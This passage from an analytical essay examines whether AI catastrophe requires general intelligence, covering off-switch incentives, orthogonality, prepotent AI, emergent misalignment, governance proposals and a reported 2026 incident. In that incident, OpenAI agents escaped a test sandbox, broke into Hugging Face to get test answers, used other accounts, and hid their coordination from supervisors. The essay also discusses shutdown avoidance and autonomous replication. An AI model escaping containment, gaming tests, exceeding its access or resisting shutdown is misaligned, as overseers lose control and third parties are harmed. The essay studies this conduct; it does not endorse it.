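With p = 0.9 and s = 0.2, the robot succeeds 72% of the time if it leaves the switch alone, so it gains by disabling the switch if the effort reduces its chance of success by less than 18 percentage points. The inequality doesn't depend on the task, so the same reasoning applies to making paperclips or curing a disease as well as to coffee. The robot doesn't need to fear death or dislike people to have this incentive.

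But the calculation matters only if disabling the switch is among the options the system compares. A Go program compares legal moves. Nothing in its search represents a power cable, so it will not protect one, however well it plays. To act on instrumental convergence, a system must have some knowledge of the world outside its task, including that it runs on a machine people can turn off. That is a kind of breadth, but much less than the definition of AGI requires, since a system could have this knowledge and still be incompetent at law, music and medicine.

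The strength of the convergence is also uncertain. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what a superintelligent agent would probably do if nobody knew anything about its desires. He found that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards keeping those desires unchanged and towards choices that leave more choices open later. He did not find a general bias towards self-preservation or gathering resources, and thought the results supported Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. But random desires are an odd sample, because companies train agents to finish long and difficult jobs, and an agent does better at most such jobs if it keeps running and has more computing power.

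How broad a system's abilities must be to out-plan people depends on how those people can respond. If their only defence is a computer network, skill at hacking may be enough, and the simulated networks that AISI's models took over had no defenders. If people can also call the police, cut the power, bring in other AI systems or offer a deal, the system has to anticipate all of these, and each requires knowledge of another subject.

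The last step, permanent loss of control, is the most demanding. People currently supply the chips, electricity and spare parts that AI systems need. To keep running against organised opposition, a system would need machines that could do this work or people willing to do it. The exception is a system that killed everyone, since it would not have to outlast them. It would need a sufficiently lethal weapon, and how much general ability making one takes depends on the weapon.

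### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, objected that the argument depends on changing the meaning of "intelligence" between its two premises. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Here "superintelligent" means far better than people in virtually every domain, so the premise is about general intelligence. The second premise is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Here "intelligence" means only skill at reaching whatever goal a system has, which they call instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon accepted each premise in its own sense, but argued that the conclusion does not follow because the senses differ.

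They then tried to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. One option is to make both premises about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, decide that some are bad and act on that decision. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips might come to find this a strange way to live. A machine better than people at everything would presumably also be better at judging and changing its goals, so it is hard to see why it would keep a foolish one.

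Now suppose that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo is superhuman at reaching its goal, but it is not a threat because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the "frame" of the game and recognize that electricity supplies and its opponents' psychology also affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon compared this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argued that a machine able to widen its frame should be able to widen it further and ask whether winning at Go is worth the trouble. In the usual stories, an improved AlphaGo can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at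 Go", a limit they considered arbitrary.

Defenders of the argument might say that no goal is better than any other, so the machine could not find a better one by reflecting. Or they might say that the machine could recognise its goal as wrong and still pursue it. Müller and Cannon replied that these are large philosophical assumptions, which people who warn of existential risk had not defended.

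Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agreed that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal. But a paperclip maximiser wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, keeping the old goal nearly always wins. Häggström described one exception, in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changes its goal, and offers a mountain of them if it does. The maximiser would then agree to care about ecosystems for the sake of the paperclips.

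Häggström also distinguished between being able to consider a thought and coming to believe it. An intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence will lead it to conclude that it isn't. Similarly, a machine that measures value only in games of Go can consider the statement that killing everyone has negative value, but the statement is false by the machine's own measure.

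Häggström acknowledged a gap in this reply. A superintelligent machine would give up its goal of making paperclips if there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's goals, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and if nobody can know them without acting on them. He named this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and was sceptical of it, because philosophers dispute all three parts. He admitted that one of his arguments was partly circular, because it assumed that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is one of the things in dispute. He added that even a perfectly moral machine might not spare humanity. If pleasure were the only good, the machine might replace people with some arrangement of matter that feels more pleasure.

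Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defended a more modest version of the orthogonality thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal can exist, both as idealised mathematical models and as physical machines. One of the models is AIXI, which chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward. Müller and Cannon themselves observed that systems like AIXI cannot revise the reward. So there is at least one coherent description of an agent that can consider everything relevant to its goal without ever questioning the goal, which is the combination they found arbitrary. However, AIXI needs unlimited computation, and showing that such agents are possible does not show how likely anyone is to build one.

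The two-senses objection fails as a refutation. Whether a power switch affects a machine's chances of success is a question of fact, and the answer is useful whatever the machine is trying to do. Observation alone does not settle whether the machine's final goal is worth having, so a machine could become very good at answering questions of fact without ever changing its judgment of that goal. Müller and Cannon's conclusion was also milder than the title of their final section, which is that there is no sound argument yet. They allowed that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

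Their paper is more successful on breadth. In every story where a Go program becomes dangerous, the program already knows about banks, electricity and human psychology, which no real Go program does. A system with a very narrow goal could therefore be dangerous, but only if it had broad knowledge. JASON's idea of AGI combined human-like purposes with human-like range, and the standard argument requires only the range.

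### Prepotent AI

To work out how wide a range of abilities an AI would need to cause a disaster, the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, started from the disaster and worked back to the abilities that could cause it. They avoided the concept of superintelligence, arguing that an AI could threaten human survival without many of the skills in Bostrom's definition. They also avoided assuming that the AI is a single agent with a goal. They defined an AI system as any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or have the same owner.

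They call an AI system *prepotent* if deploying it would change the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

- The change is at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should.

Electricity arguably meets the first condition but not the second, since people could switch it off if they all decided to. Prepotent AI need not be hostile. Critch and Krueger fear it because people can live only within a narrow range of conditions, such as temperature, air pressure and radiation, while machines can work on Mars or at the bottom of the sea. Most large changes to the planet would leave it uninhabitable if they went on long enough. An unstoppable transformation would probably kill people as a side effect,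 unless somebody had taken great care to keep the changes within the range that people can survive.

Critch and Krueger listed three abilities that might each make a system prepotent. *Technological autonomy* is the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new research and engineering. *Replication speed* is a system's ability to copy itself and use up physical resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene. *Social acumen* is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. They did not claim the list was complete.

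Critch and Krueger's case that superintelligence isn't needed rests mainly on a comparison with a virus. A virus can kill a large animal by taking its cells apart to make copies of itself, without being more intelligent than the animal in any meaningful sense. It only has to get past the immune system, which they call "a domain-specific problem". If civilisation has a similar weakness, an AI system might exploit it while being incompetent at everything else.

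Technological autonomy is the least likely of the three to exist without broad ability. To outperform the world's scientists and engineers combined, a system would need to know chemistry, materials, manufacturing and logistics, and to recover when an experiment or a delivery goes wrong. Such a system could lack humour or political judgement and so fall short of AGI, but it would not be narrow. Many specialised systems, each handling one industry, could meet the requirement together, which Critch and Krueger's definition of a system allows, but something would still have to coordinate them. A system that was good only at AI research is more troubling, because it might design a successor with the range it lacked, and so lead to a catastrophe through a general system while being narrow itself.

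Fast replication is the best candidate for a narrow route to loss of control. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, have disrupted networks since the 1980s with almost no intelligence. Critch and Krueger pointed out that the internet has no owner and would be hard to shut down by legitimate means. But a worm runs on computers that people power and maintain. It does not consume the Earth's resources, and people have contained every worm so far by patching machines and disconnecting them. People can also invent new defences during an outbreak, unlike an animal, which has to fight a virus with the immune system it has. A replicator would therefore have to keep changing to stay ahead of them.

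*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines *autonomous replication* as the ability of an AI system to copy itself, spread across computing infrastructure and adapt to obstacles without human help. It adds that copies which earned more money or were better at avoiding detection would crowd out the others. Natural selection might then produce some of the adaptation that would otherwise require intelligence, just as viruses evolve resistance to drugs without understanding them. But selection needs many generations and some variation between copies, and people would be looking for a way to stop them in the meantime.

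Tests of language models suggest that replication requires a mix of skills. In 2025, AISI tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o on relevant tasks. Both did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at the rest, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Both models were already old when the report came out, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The uneven results are more informative, because a system that can rent a server but cannot do the other tasks has not replicated.

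It is harder to judge whether social acumen needs general intelligence. Critch and Krueger give the example of the Holocaust, which they attribute in part to the "highly influential natural language outputs" of one man at a time of geopolitical unrest. A recommendation algorithm that chooses what billions of people read is narrow and has some influence over them, but it has no plan to gain control of anything. Persuading governments to hand over their resources would take fairly broad knowledge, including of politics, economics and the particular people in charge.

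The definition also presents a difficulty, because an AI that was only persuasive would fail Critch and Krueger's second condition. Like a dictator, it would depend on other people to carry out its orders, and they could stop it if everyone suddenly agreed to. It would become prepotent only once it had used its influence to get control of something that people could not take back, such as weapons or automated industry. Persuasion may therefore be more a way to acquire the other two abilities than a substitute for them.

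By this analysis, replication is the only plausible way for a narrow system to become unstoppable, and nobody has built anything close to a narrow system that could do this. Critch and Krueger were right that a catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence, but it does seem to require ability across several fields. General-purpose models already have some of that ability, whether or not they count as AGI.

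### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The standard argument assumes that a system may end up with a goal its designers did not want. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published evidence of how easily this happens. They took language models that already had safety training and fine-tuned them (trained them a little further) on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes that the users had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. Betley and colleagues called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

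The researchers also trained models on two comparison sets, one of secure code and one of insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that neither set produced the effect, so the flawed code did not cause it by itself. A likely explanation is that the models learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code, and applied it elsewhere. The follow-up study also reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised for programming.

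The models in this experiment were general-purpose, although they were fine-tuned on narrow data, so the result is not a case of narrow AI turning dangerous. Even the programming model had learned from enough ordinary text to hold a conversation. The same fine-tuning would only have made a pure code-completion program worse at completing code. The misbehaviour spread to other subjects because the same network handled all of them, and a developer who changes a general-purpose model for one purpose may change it for others without noticing. The experiment is weaker evidence about goals, because giving an alarming answer one time in five does not amount to pursuing a goal, and Betley's models showed no sign of a plan.

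### The July 2026 incident

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, a system would have to combine several abilities in sequence, over a long time and in the real world, to escape control. The report judged that "This level of integration and robustness is beyond current systems". Researchers had seen rudimentary forms of the relevant abilities in laboratories, but the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. The abilities were improving, however, and nobody knew when they would become dangerous.

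Five months later, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, announced an unusually automated cyberattack on its systems. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company went to the police before it knew who was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals and was testing how well they could hack in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. They also gained access to accounts on four other online services and used two of them to help with the attack.

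OpenAI wrote that the models had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". Omohundro had predicted something close to this 18 years earlier. The models' goal was to solve a set of exercises, and they acquired internet access and other people's accounts because these were useful for it. The incident also bears on Müller and Cannon's objection. The models widened the frame from the exercises to the company that might be storing the answers, but as far as OpenAI's account shows, they did not question whether a good score was worth a break-in. Neither model was superintelligent, but the combination that Müller and Cannon had found implausible appeared in a working system.

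A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI trained models to be good at hacking, turned down their refusals, told them to hack and then did not contain them properly. The incident would have been much stranger if an agent handling customer complaints had done the same. OpenAI's account also does not describe any attempt by the models to avoid being shut down, the behaviour the standard argument relies on most. Evidence of that behaviour still comes from laboratories. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, noted in a preliminary report that AI systems in controlled tests had overridden their safety instructions to avoid shutdown, according to the news outlet Rudaw.

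The UN panel returned to the incident in its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The brief lists three things that researchers had long feared in combination: an AI system whose goal is not what people intended, enough ability to act on that goal, and surroundings that fail to prevent it. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said all three had now come together in a real system. The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, so an incident that people did stop can still count. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

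Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had drawn the wrong lesson. They saw the incident as mainly a failure of corporate oversight, and thought that treating it as a technical mystery distracted from the company's liability. They have a point about responsibility, since OpenAI chose the test, the safeguards and the environment. But both explanations can be true, and security matters more when a system is trying to get around it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI itself gave neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson.

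In September, OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents escaped from a secure test environment, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). The company had improved its security after the Hugging Face attack in July, but not enough to prevent the escape. This makes it harder to attribute the July attack to a single careless mistake, though the problem could still lie with either the models or the company.

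These events have made part of the February report's judgement out of date. Models did carry out a long sequence of actions against a real company, which the report had described as beyond them. The rest of the judgement still holds. The models were mostly hacking, using some general knowledge to work out where to look, and security staff at both companies noticed them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, repeated the view that current capabilities are insufficient for loss of control, but warned that evidence for each of the component abilities was growing. It also pointed out that a system would not have to escape if people deliberately released it.

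No real system has yet prevented people from recovering control. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion in July, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. To survive that, the prototype would have needed a working copy on computers that OpenAI did not control, and a way to keep those computers running after their owners found out.

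## Whether narrow tools can be kept narrow

If a system needs both broad knowledge and the freedom to act before it can escape control, governments could ban systems that have both without restricting other AI. Hospitals could still use AI to read medical images, and chemists could still use protein models. This would turn JASON's distinction between AGI and ordinary AI into a legal boundary that someone would have to enforce.

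In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished AI tools from AI agents and gave Google Maps as an example of a tool. It works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. A *tool AI* in this sense returns information or a plan and leaves people to act on it, however capable the system is. This distinction is separate from how narrow a system is, since a chatbot that only answers questions is a general tool and a self-driving car is a narrow agent.

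### What the proposals would stop

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, would restrict AI according to three properties. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) reads AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence", where autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. He thinks the risks are greatest when a system has a high degree of all three. According to the essay's website, such systems "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure".

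Aguirre wants a hard international limit on computing power to prevent superintelligence. For AGI he relies first on liability, because courts can apply it sooner than a new regulator could start work. A company whose system had all three properties would pay for any harm it caused, even if the company had been careful, and its executives could in some cases face criminal charges. If the system lacked one of the properties, the company would be liable only if it was at fault. His examples of such systems are a self-driving car, a limited personal assistant, and a capable general system that cannot act independently.

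Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of machine in February 2025. Their "Scientist AI" is "designed to explain the world from observations, as opposed to taking actions in it". One part generates theories that might explain the data, and another uses the theories to answer questions:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The Scientist AI combines the predictions of all the theories, so it should report doubt when plausible theories disagree. It has no goal in the world, and therefore no reason to protect itself. Bengio and colleagues hoped it would speed up research and restrain other AI. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the Scientist AI.

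The much shorter Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on October 22, 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Its signatories include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon. The prohibition would apply to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That is a very high bar, and the statement proposes no limits on AI that falls below it.

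In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the demand into a bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary they issued on September 3, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across many kinds of task, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second is a system with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

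The first definition had changed by the time they released the bill on September 23. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, described it as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The summary's wording would have permanently banned a machine that merely matched people at most tasks, which would be close to AGI. The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

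The bill had no number when it was released, and news coverage since then has reported no hearing or vote. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but it faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Drexler's services and Branwen's objection

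All these proposals assume that people can get most of what they want from AI without the forbidden kind. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for this in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He started from the way companies develop software such as translators, route finders and fraud detectors, each with its own inputs, budget and deadline. He called these *services*.

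Making a new service is also a series of tasks, such as collecting data, choosing a design, training a model and testing it. Services can take over each of these. Once they can do them all, a society can have a service for any job it wants, and the whole collection is as general as an AGI would be. But no part of the collection has a goal beyond its own job. AI would still improve AI, but this would happen across an industry, with people choosing what to build next and reading the test results.

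Drexler also distinguished breadth of knowledge from breadth of purpose. A good translation system needs some knowledge of chemistry and law, because people translate texts about both, but that knowledge doesn't give it any purpose beyond translation. He thought a unified agent was possible, and expected advanced services to make one easier to build while leaving people with less need for it and better means of containing it.

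The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen had published the main objection three years earlier, in reply to proposals for tool AI. Branwen argued that agents would be worth more money than tools, because a person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive. Agents would also learn better, because a system that chooses which examples to study, how long to think and which experiment to run would get more out of the same computing power than one that takes whatever it is given. Those choices are actions, so training a system to make them well makes it more like an agent. If Branwen was right, companies that started with tools would keep turning them into agents, even if nobody wanted AGI.

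The argument about learning is weaker than it seems. A system could manage its own calculations cleverly and still, like a chess program, do nothing in the world except print an answer. The argument about money is harder to rebut, as a small example shows.

### Joining four parts

Suppose a company wants an enzyme that breaks down a common plastic. It owns four pieces of software:

- a language model, which answers questions in text;
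- a protein model, which takes a sequence of amino acids and predicts how stable and active the protein will be;
- a planner, which takes a goal and a list of permitted steps and finds the cheapest order for them;
- a laboratory interface, which passes instructions to robots that mix liquids and returns their measurements.

At first the only agent is a chemist, who carries every result from one program to the next. Then an engineer writes a script that sends the language model's suggested sequences to the protein model and returns the scores. The two models can go through thousands of candidates overnight, but they still produce only a ranked list. The planner turns the list into a schedule of experiments, but someone still has to start the robots.

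Next, the engineer connects the laboratory, and the chemist approves each run. If a run takes 10 minutes and the chemist needs 50 minutes on average to notice the result and approve the next one, a hundred runs take 100 hours. Without the approvals they take less than 17. So the engineer sends the measurements straight back to the language model and lets it order the next run. At each step t, the system now chooses

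aₜ = f(g, o₁, …, oₜ)

where g is the goal, the o's are the measurements so far and aₜ is the next experiment. That makes the system an agent. Nobody has trained anything or improved any of the four parts. The new code might run to a few dozen lines.

The system is not yet a general agent, because it can act only on liquids. If the engineer took out the language model, the other three parts could still adjust a sequence, test it and adjust it again, but they would have no information about who owned the laboratory or where its power came from. With the language model, the system has that information but cannot use it until someone adds an interface that accepts open-ended commands, such as a web browser, perhaps so that the system can order its own chemicals. The language model had the general knowledge from the start. Returning the results without a person in between made the system an agent,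 and the browser gave it the ability to act generally.

Replacing the language model with a Scientist AI would do little to change this. The engineer could ask it for the probability that each possible experiment leads to a working enzyme, then send the robots the experiment with the highest probability. The whole system would then have a goal, even though the predictor would still have none of its own. Non-agentic design removes the danger that a model acquires goals during training, but a user can still add a goal afterwards.

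### What each definition would catch

Applied to the enzyme project, the definitions give quite different results.

| Rule | Language model alone | Protein model alone | All the parts in a loop, with a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's three properties | Ordinary liability, because it is passive | Ordinary liability, because it is narrow and passive | Strict liability, if it is capable and independent enough |
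| Statement on Superintelligence | Caught only if it outperforms all humans at nearly everything | Not caught | Caught only if it outperforms all humans at nearly everything |
| 2026 bill, permanent ban | Caught if it beats people in most domains, even though it is passive | Not caught on performance; perhaps caught if it helps design weapons | Caught if it beats people in most domains or could disempower humanity |
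| 2026 bill, pause | Caught if training took 10^25 operations | Probably not caught | Caught only if one of its models is |

Aguirre's test is the only one of these in which connecting the parts directly affects the result. Its weakness is that all three properties come in degrees. The chemist who approves every run keeps autonomy low, but not if they approve 500 runs a day without reading them, and a court would have to find out whether they read them. The bill's performance test avoids this problem by ignoring autonomy, so it could ban a very good question-answering system that never acts, which is roughly what Bengio wants to build.

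The bill's weapons clause does not depend on whether an AI system is general. Read literally, it could apply to a narrow biological model that someone might misuse, so Sanders and Casar do not seem to fully trust the boundary between general and narrow AI either.

A *compute threshold* is the easiest rule to apply, because developers can count operations before training begins. For a language model, the count is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Aguirre cites an estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which ran ChatGPT in 2023, so the bill's pause would cover even a model that old. By contrast, ESM3, one of the largest protein models of 2024, took about 10^24.

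Lawmakers have not agreed on a threshold for training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. An earlier Senate bill, introduced by the Republican Josh Hawley, uses 10^26, according to the legislative tracker Congress Docket. Hawley's definition of superintelligence also includes long periods of autonomous operation, as LegisLetter's *S. 2938* explains, which brings it closer to Aguirre's. The bill went to committee in September 2025. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10^26 for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences, because a general threshold would have missed them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

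Any fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists several causes in its comments on a draft California report, including more efficient algorithms and *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition which found that the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations now would take about a tenth as many in two and a half years. LawAI still thought regulators needed thresholds, but wanted them to be easy to update.

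In the enzyme example, the threshold would miss the most important step, which is connecting the parts to make the system an agent. That step takes no training, so it doesn't change the count.

### Agents in business, 2025 and 2026

Companies have since tested the prediction in Branwen's argument about money. Aguirre noted in March 2025 that AI companies had informally named that year the "year of the agent". In January, OpenAI had released Operator, which uses a web browser on a customer's behalf. Programming agents sold best. By December, six months after the general release of its programming agent, Claude Code, Anthropic was earning revenue from it at a rate of $1 billion a year.

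Customers also began to hand over more of the work. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that the share of conversations in its consumer app in which someone delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Among businesses that connected their own software to its models, 77% of use followed a pattern of automation. These are one company's figures, and its customers include many programmers, but the trend is the one Branwen expected.

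Most firms moved more cautiously. In a McKinsey survey from November 2025, 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% said they were experimenting. The research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of costs, unclear benefits or poor risk controls.

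Errors that accumulate over many steps probably explain much of this. Aguirre calculated that an agent needs to be about 97% reliable at each step to finish a 20-step task half the time. At 99.5%, it would finish about 90% of the time. A small improvement in the model can turn a useless agent into a profitable one. Firms that kept people in the loop in 2025 because agents made mistakes had less reason to do so as mistakes became rarer.

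Building an agent did not require a large company. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw, a free program, as a weekend project, and it became very popular early in 2026. It connects a commercial language model to a person's email, files and messaging apps, and lets the model act through them. Steinberger wrote the connections, like the engineer in the enzyme example, but did not train a model.

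Drexler was right that an agent would usually get a bounded job, such as fixing a bug, and stop when it had finished. But companies used the same general-purpose model to fix bugs, read contracts and book flights instead of building a separate system for each job, and a user can widen an agent's job by typing another sentence. Bounded services built on general models are less reassuring than the specialised services he described.

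Drexler had also argued that people could prevent AI systems from colluding by using varied systems with different information and roles. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of closely related models working on the same test. More than a thousand of them took part, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide their cheating and their coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. Because the agents lacked the variety Drexler called for, the attack does not refute his claim. Still, firms will often prefer many copies of the best model to a mixture of weaker ones, and such copies offer little of the protection he had in mind.

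### Can anyone enforce the line?

Aguirre proposes that governments control the chips. ASML is the only company that makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those chips, and a few firms such as NVIDIA design them. A limit on computing power would therefore need the cooperation of only a handful of companies, and most computer owners would never notice it.

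The chips could also do part of the enforcing. Many phones already contain a secret key that lets them block unapproved software. AI chips with similar keys could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. They could also stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licence. Their replies to a server could show roughly where they are. If a chip returns a signed message within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of the server, because the signal cannot travel faster than light.

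Aguirre would cap both the computation used to train an AI system and the speed at which it runs, and he would count all the connected networks and software as one system. This addresses the problem in the enzyme example better than a training threshold does. A thousand agents working at once need a lot of chips, so a speed limit could stop them even if every model in the system was legal. It would not stop a single agent like OpenClaw, which needs no more computing power than a busy chatbot. Liability might deter a company from selling such an agent, but it is less likely to deter a hobbyist who gives one away and has little money to lose.

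The other proposals depend less on drawing the line precisely. Bengio and colleagues expected some people to build agents anyway, which is partly why they wanted a Scientist AI to check what agents do. The Statement on Superintelligence contains no enforcement plan. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures from companies whose leaders say the technology might cause extinction, rather than a ban in the usual sense.

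Casar faced a different complaint, that a pause in the United States alone would let other countries go ahead. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. Casar told reporters that leaving companies to set their own limits "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call. That is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address that complaint. Aguirre considers agreement between the United States and China essential, but Trump told the United Nations the same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

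Sanders had also tried an approach that needs no definition of AGI. The U.S. Senate's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (March 2026) would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards. Inspectors can find a building site much more easily than an AI agent, but the moratorium would hold back all AI, including narrow tools such as a hospital's image reader.

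Aguirre concedes that a computing limit is a blunt tool and is unlikely to prevent an AGI capable of serious harm unless the limit is "quite low". A limit that low would also rule out many of the general-purpose models that companies already sell. Governments could still exempt protein models and self-driving cars, but they would be restricting a large part of mainstream AI, far more than the small research area JASON had in mind.

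## Biological weapons: specialised models and general ones

Biology is the hardest test for JASON's claim because it is the field in which a narrow model could plausibly do the most harm. A pathogen needs no goals or knowledge to cause harm, and it copies itself without anyone supplying chips or electricity. Yet most of the proposed limits on general AI would not cover protein models.

### Wider access and worse weapons

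The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that two kinds of AI affect the danger in different ways. Large language models may widen the group of people who could carry out an attack, because they explain existing knowledge to people who lack it. *Biological design tools*, which are narrow models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes, may raise the worst harm that an attack could do. A simple product shows how the two combine:

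expected harm = A × p × H

Here A is the number of groups that attempt an attack, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average harm from a success. Language models mainly raise A and p, and design tools mainly raise H. If language models doubled p and design tools doubled H, expected harm would quadruple. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a similar formula, threat × vulnerability × consequence, and warns that AI may raise all three at once.

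Sandbrink's main example of how language models might lower barriers to biological weapons was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make such weapons in the 1990s. Its chief biologist had a doctorate in virology and protocols for part of the work, but still failed. Sandbrink thought the biologist might have succeeded if an AI assistant had helped him find his mistakes. Much of what a biologist knows is *tacit knowledge*, which nobody has written down. Sandbrink expected AI to help with the parts that people can put into words, such as small adjustments to a procedure, and to help much less with manual skill.

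Sandbrink's argument about design tools starts from the hypothesis that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing their hosts. A designer might optimise for both, even though evolution would not. He wrote that this could eventually produce pathogens "capable of posing an existential threat". He also called the risks largely speculative, and thought that designing such a pathogen would take a lot of skill, time and money even with AI.

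### What specialised models have done

The best-known early demonstration involved chemistry. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors describe an experiment that a small drug discovery company ran while preparing a talk on misuse for a Swiss government conference. The company's software normally rewarded molecules that might work as drugs and penalised those it predicted to be toxic. The researchers made it reward toxicity instead, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known nerve agents and new substances that it predicted would be more toxic. They ran it on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

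The demonstration shows that a small change to a narrow tool's objective can make it dangerous without general intelligence. It is not evidence about extinction, because the toxicity was only predicted and a chemical doesn't spread from one victim to the next. The researchers made none of the substances and withheld the details.

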